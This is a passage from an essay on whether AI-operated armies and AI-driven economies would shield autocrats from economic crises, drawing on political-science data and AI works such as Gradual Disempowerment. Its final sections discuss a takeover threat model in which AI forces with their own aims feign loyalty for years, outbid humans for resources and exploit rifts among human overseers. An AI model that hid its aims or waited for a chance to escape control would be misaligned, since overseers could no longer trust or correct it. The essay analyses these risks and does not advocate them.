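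Economic growth matters even to leaders with few supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that each extra percentage point of growth lowers such a leader's risk of removal by about 4 per cent. By that estimate, a change from 3 per cent growth to a 5 per cent contraction would raise the risk by nearly 40 per cent. They find no clear effect of growth on the risk for leaders with the largest coalitions.

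Some of this extra danger presumably comes from having less money for supporters, a problem AI-operated forces would not solve. But a one-standard-deviation rise in strikes, riots and other mass unrest over three years also increased these leaders' risk of removal by 20 to 30 per cent, although the estimate was not statistically significant once Bueno de Mesquita and Smith controlled for repression.

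### What the public can demand

Ordinary people get something from dictators too. *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, by Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef, models this as a deal between a ruler and a typical citizen. The ruler offers a mix of public spending and political influence just good enough to prevent a revolt.

The size of the offer depends on how likely a revolt is to succeed. Suppose, for simplicity, that a successful revolt wins the citizens benefits worth 100 and a failed one wins them nothing. If a revolt has a 30 per cent chance of success, it is worth 30 to them, so the ruler has to offer at least that much. If AI-operated forces cut the chance to 1 per cent, an offer worth 1 is enough. If AI production also made the country ten times richer, a successful revolt would be worth 1,000, but the ruler would still have to offer only 10. If a revolt had no chance, the ruler would not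 have to offer anything.

Desai and colleagues tested the model on up to 80 non-democracies between 1975 and 1999. They looked at non-tax revenue, which includes state oil company profits, fees and fines. A government with twice as much of this revenue per person spent about 15 per cent more on welfare, other things being equal, and its political rights score was only about a hundredth of the scale lower. When they allowed for lasting differences between countries, the increase in welfare spending fell to about 7 per cent and the effect on rights was no longer statistically significant. On these figures, rulers with more non-tax revenue spend some of it on welfare, but it gives them very little extra freedom to restrict rights.

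The introduction to *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* says the bargain tends to break down in military dictatorships, but the detailed results mostly contradict this. Under serving officers, doubling non-tax revenue was associated with 26 per cent more welfare spending, compared with 12 per cent under civilians. These figures leave out spending on the armed forces, which Desai and colleagues think may serve as a kind of welfare in military regimes.

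In the simple model, a stronger army makes revolt less likely to succeed, so the ruler can offer the people less. In the data, however, governments that spent twice as much on their militaries spent about 17 per cent more on welfare, though they allowed slightly fewer political rights. A ruler who can repress people may still spend money on their welfare. But the soldiers in this sample were human, and rulers had a reason to fund the schools and hospitals that the soldiers' parents and children used. An AI-operated army would not give a ruler that reason.

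### Income that does not depend on the people

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxes on its people's work. Krishnarajan studied autocracies from 1875 to 2014 and found that income from natural resources protected their leaders during economic crises. This income was steady, increased their capacity to repress and gave them better access to foreign credit. Leaders without it faced a markedly higher risk of irregular removal. Like Houle and colleagues, he also used changes in the world economy to check for reverse causation.

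Kuwait's ruling family survived long recessions in the 1970s and early 1980s, and Omar Bongo of Gabon survived one that lasted from 1977 to 1988. But Hastings Banda survived two recessions in Malawi, which had no oil. Krishnarajan's finding also does not show how oil would have affected Uruguay or Brazil, where nobody removed the officers irregularly.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find a similar benefit for individual leaders with small coalitions, but none for those with large coalitions. For small-coalition leaders, extra non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of output cut the risk of removal by about half, and extra oil exports of the same size cut it by about 20 per cent. When the analysis included both oil and foreign aid, neither estimate was statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

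They trace the benefit to a ruler's choice about what they call coordination goods, such as a free press, easy communication and the right to meet. These help people do business but also organise against the government. If closing newspapers and restricting travel cut a country's private output by 10 per cent, a government that raises its whole budget of 200 from taxes on that output would lose 20, while one that gets 180 from oil and 20 from taxes would lose only 2. The oil-rich ruler can therefore stop people organising with little loss of revenue, while the other may have to improve their lives instead.

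AI production would probably make this choice even easier. If people were no longer doing the work, a ruler could stop them from reading criticism of the government or meeting to discuss it with little loss of output, as long as data centres kept the fast connections they need with one another.

Income that does not come from taxpayers protects a ruler only if it keeps coming in during the slump and the ruler controls it. Oil did not save Mexico from default in 1982, and Bolivia's cocaine trade enriched officers but not the treasury.

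### When a state lives on AI output

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the comparison with oil states to AI. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither could function without human work. If AI replaces that work, people could gradually lose influence, even if no AI system tries to take power.

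Historically, a state that needed taxes and soldiers had reason to educate its people and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this applied to some dictatorships too. They argue that the need to invest in education in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

Taxes on work would shrink as AI took over. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from taxes on labour, as a share of output:

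(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which includes AI systems, and ε measures how strongly taxable work falls as taxes rise. If ε is 1 and capital receives 40 per cent of income, a government could raise at most 37.5 per cent of output by taxing labour. If capital received 90 per cent, the limit would be about 9 per cent. The government could still tax AI companies, but then its revenue would depend on them.

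Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect powerful governments and companies to lose interest in people's schooling, health and incomes once these no longer bring in money. They consider AI more dangerous than oil in this respect. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, staff the ministries and guard the palace, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. A state with capable enough AI and robots would not need those workers or have that reason to develop other industries.

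Oil states have treated their people very differently, though. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and between 1995 and 2014 both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

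Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. A ruler with oil may therefore have a political reason to look after the public even without a financial one. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a ruler with AI, since surveillance would reveal plots early and armed drones could defeat an uprising. Their argument is sound if the forces work as the ruler intends, and it implies that control of those forces matters more than the source of the ruler's money.

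AI income would also depend on the domestic economy much more directly than oil income does, which makes the comparison with oil states less alarming when it comes to slumps. Kuwait can sell oil abroad during a domestic recession, so the recession does not empty its treasury. A state that lived on AI output would lose revenue at once if AI companies lost customers or their data centres stood idle. The evidence from oil states suggests that a ruler could ignore the collapse of jobs and wages, but it gives no reason to think that a ruler could ignore the collapse of AI production.

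### Whether politics could protect people

*How to Count AIs* (2026), one of several replies to *Gradual Disempowerment*, proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents. It argues that people would keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct help to people who lost their jobs. This might work in an established democracy. Norway, for example, already had honest officials and a well-rooted democracy when it found oil, and it invested much of the revenue in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. But people in a dictatorship don't have the voting power this argument relies on.

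Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in the remedy of government payments. If people live on these payments and no longer fund the government through taxes, the government gains economic power over them. A future government could reduce the payments, and people who earned nothing would find it hard to resist the cut.

Irwin and colleagues recommend introducing a token tax before governments lose their reason to care about their people. This is a surcharge on the units of text or other data that an AI model processes. At a rate of 10 per cent, a provider charging a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The country where people used the AI would collect the tax, even if the computers were abroad. The tax could replace some of the revenue lost from wages, but the government would then depend on AI output for that revenue, so the tax would protect people only if the government had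 other reasons to spend the money on them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another reply, accepts that states could lose their reason to put citizens' interests first, and that power could pass to a few officials, executives and owners. It questions whether those people would lose power too, unless the AI systems were misaligned, that is, pursued aims their owners did not intend. It considers AI-enabled coups more worrying than this slow concentration of power, because they could leave power in even fewer hands.

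A human ruler whose forces obey orders still has reason to care about a slump, because such a ruler has human rivals and wants money and security. If the forces have their own aims, the ruler may be as dispensable as everyone else.

### The old pressures on a ruler with obedient forces

Strikes would lose most of their power. Bolivia's tin miners could win higher wages in 1982 because the government needed the tin and could not mine it without them. If machines did the mining, a strike would not hurt the government. Technicians who repaired the machines might keep some bargaining power until robots could do that work too.

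The ruler might not hear that people were suffering. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes Australia's Robodebt scandal, in which an automated system demanded repayments from welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing. Because poor people found the notices so hard to challenge, the government could continue a disastrous policy for longer than it could have with human officials, who would have been overwhelmed by complaints. The scandal still ended in a Royal Commission. A dictator could forbid such an inquiry, but filtering out bad news is risky for the dictator too, because a system that learned to suppress complaints about hunger might also suppress reports of a failing power station.

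Business owners would probably keep more influence than workers, though there would be fewer owners. São Paulo's factory owners had to persuade politicians to desert the government, but in an AI economy, whoever owned the main chip factory or electricity company could threaten the ruler more directly. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that power might come to depend on land, capital, resources and control over AI. A ruler could seize the companies, but would then have to find competent, loyal managers. AI managers might solve that problem if the ruler could trust them.

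Foreign creditors could become more dangerous in countries that do not make or host their own computing. Irwin and colleagues describe a "Compute North" of rich countries with advanced chips and a "Compute South" that has to rent them. If a slump halved the value of such a country's currency, its computing bill would double in local money, much as dollar debts did in Chile in 1982. A bank could refuse to make a new loan, but a computing provider could act faster by cutting off the computing that the army depends on.

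Spare parts create a similar dependence. Soldiers can go unpaid for a few months, but a drone cannot fly without a battery. A ruler could stockpile chips and parts, which would help during a short interruption in supply but not during a slump that lasted for years, the kind that Krishnarajan found most dangerous to governments.

The absence of human officers would make the most difference. On the night of Chile's plebiscite, General Matthei and the police commander refused to help Pinochet overturn the result. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government with human forces also cannot badly mistreat the communities its soldiers come from without risking a revolt or losing the soldiers' protection. Obedient AI-operated forces would not refuse an order to overturn a vote, and they would have no relatives among the protesters.

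AI-operated forces would also remove an easy way out of power. Unlike a junta, a ruler who relied on them could not return to the barracks, and a successor would take over the weapons. Such a ruler would resemble the personalist leaders Geddes describes, who usually answer opposition with repression rather than negotiation. She considers their regimes more likely than others to end in bloodshed. If economic failure did bring down such a ruler, the end might be much more violent than in Uruguay, where the military negotiated its exit at the Naval Club.

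The most likely threat would come from the humans still in charge. Someone has to approve orders, maintain the software and decide who replaces a sick ruler. When there is less money or electricity to share, these people may quarrel over it, as Argentina's generals quarrelled over economic policy. The ruler's age could also start a quarrel. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, each extra year of age raised the risk of removal by about 4 per cent for leaders with small coalitions, probably because supporters doubted that an ageing leader could keep rewarding them.

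### How much longer such a ruler might last

The exit formula used for AI-run economic management can also show what happens when crises become less dangerous to a ruler. The table uses the same invented 15 per cent chance of a crisis each year and 5 per cent chance of losing power in a normal year.

| Chance of losing power in a crisis year (%) | Expected rule (years) | Expected rule with half as many crises (years) |
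|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.4 | 14.5 |
| 15 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, the ruler is no more likely to lose power in a crisis year than in any other. The ruler can expect 20 years in power however well or badly the AI manager runs the economy. Better management would still save people's jobs and savings.

This row applies to a slump that hurts the public but not the ruler's supporters, computers or forces. A slump that stopped chip imports would belong nearer the top of the table. The ruler would therefore have reason to ask the AI manager to protect the electricity supply, the data centres and the incomes of a few hundred important people. If those targets were met, the ruler could consider the economy a success even while most of the population had no income.

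AI-operated forces might also make normal years safer, which could matter more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that a large increase in non-tax revenue roughly halved a leader's risk. If AI halved the chance of losing power in every year, crisis or not, expected rule in the first row would double to about 23 years. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, it would be 50 years, longer than most people who reach high office have left to live. Death and succession would then matter more than economic crises, at least for a human ruler.

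### Forces with aims of their own

AI-operated forces with their own aims might obey the ruler only while obedience suited those aims. The ruler could have trouble knowing this in advance, because loyal forces and forces waiting for a better opportunity might carry out the same orders for years. A slump could reveal the difference if the ruler tried to save electricity by switching off some of the forces.

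Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state run by AI might treat humans as a nuisance to manage, and that AI systems might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. Brutal governments of the past still needed people to farm, fight and keep records, so a government that could not keep enough of them alive eventually collapsed. AI systems that could maintain themselves would not face that limit.

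| Event | Human ruler with obedient forces | Forces with aims of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment and falling wages | Little danger unless supporters suffer too | Little effect once they can do without human workers |
| Shortage of electricity, chips or parts | Less income and fewer working machines | A direct threat to their ability to operate |
| Loss of foreign credit or rented computing | Dangerous if the country imports computing or parts | Dangerous only while they rely on foreign suppliers |
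| Quarrel among the humans in charge | Probably the likeliest way to lose power | An opportunity, unless one side can still switch them off |

AI systems with different aims could also disagree among themselves, and an electricity shortage would give them something to fight over. It is hard to judge whether they would split as armies do. Copies of a single model might cooperate far better than Argentina's army and navy did, while systems from rival companies might not cooperate at all.

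The forces would depend on humans for as long as humans made their chips, ran their power stations or repaired their machines. Until that changed, a slump that put those workers out of a job or closed their factories would affect the forces too. A strike by a few thousand technicians might achieve more than a march by a million people, but it would have to happen before machines could replace the technicians.
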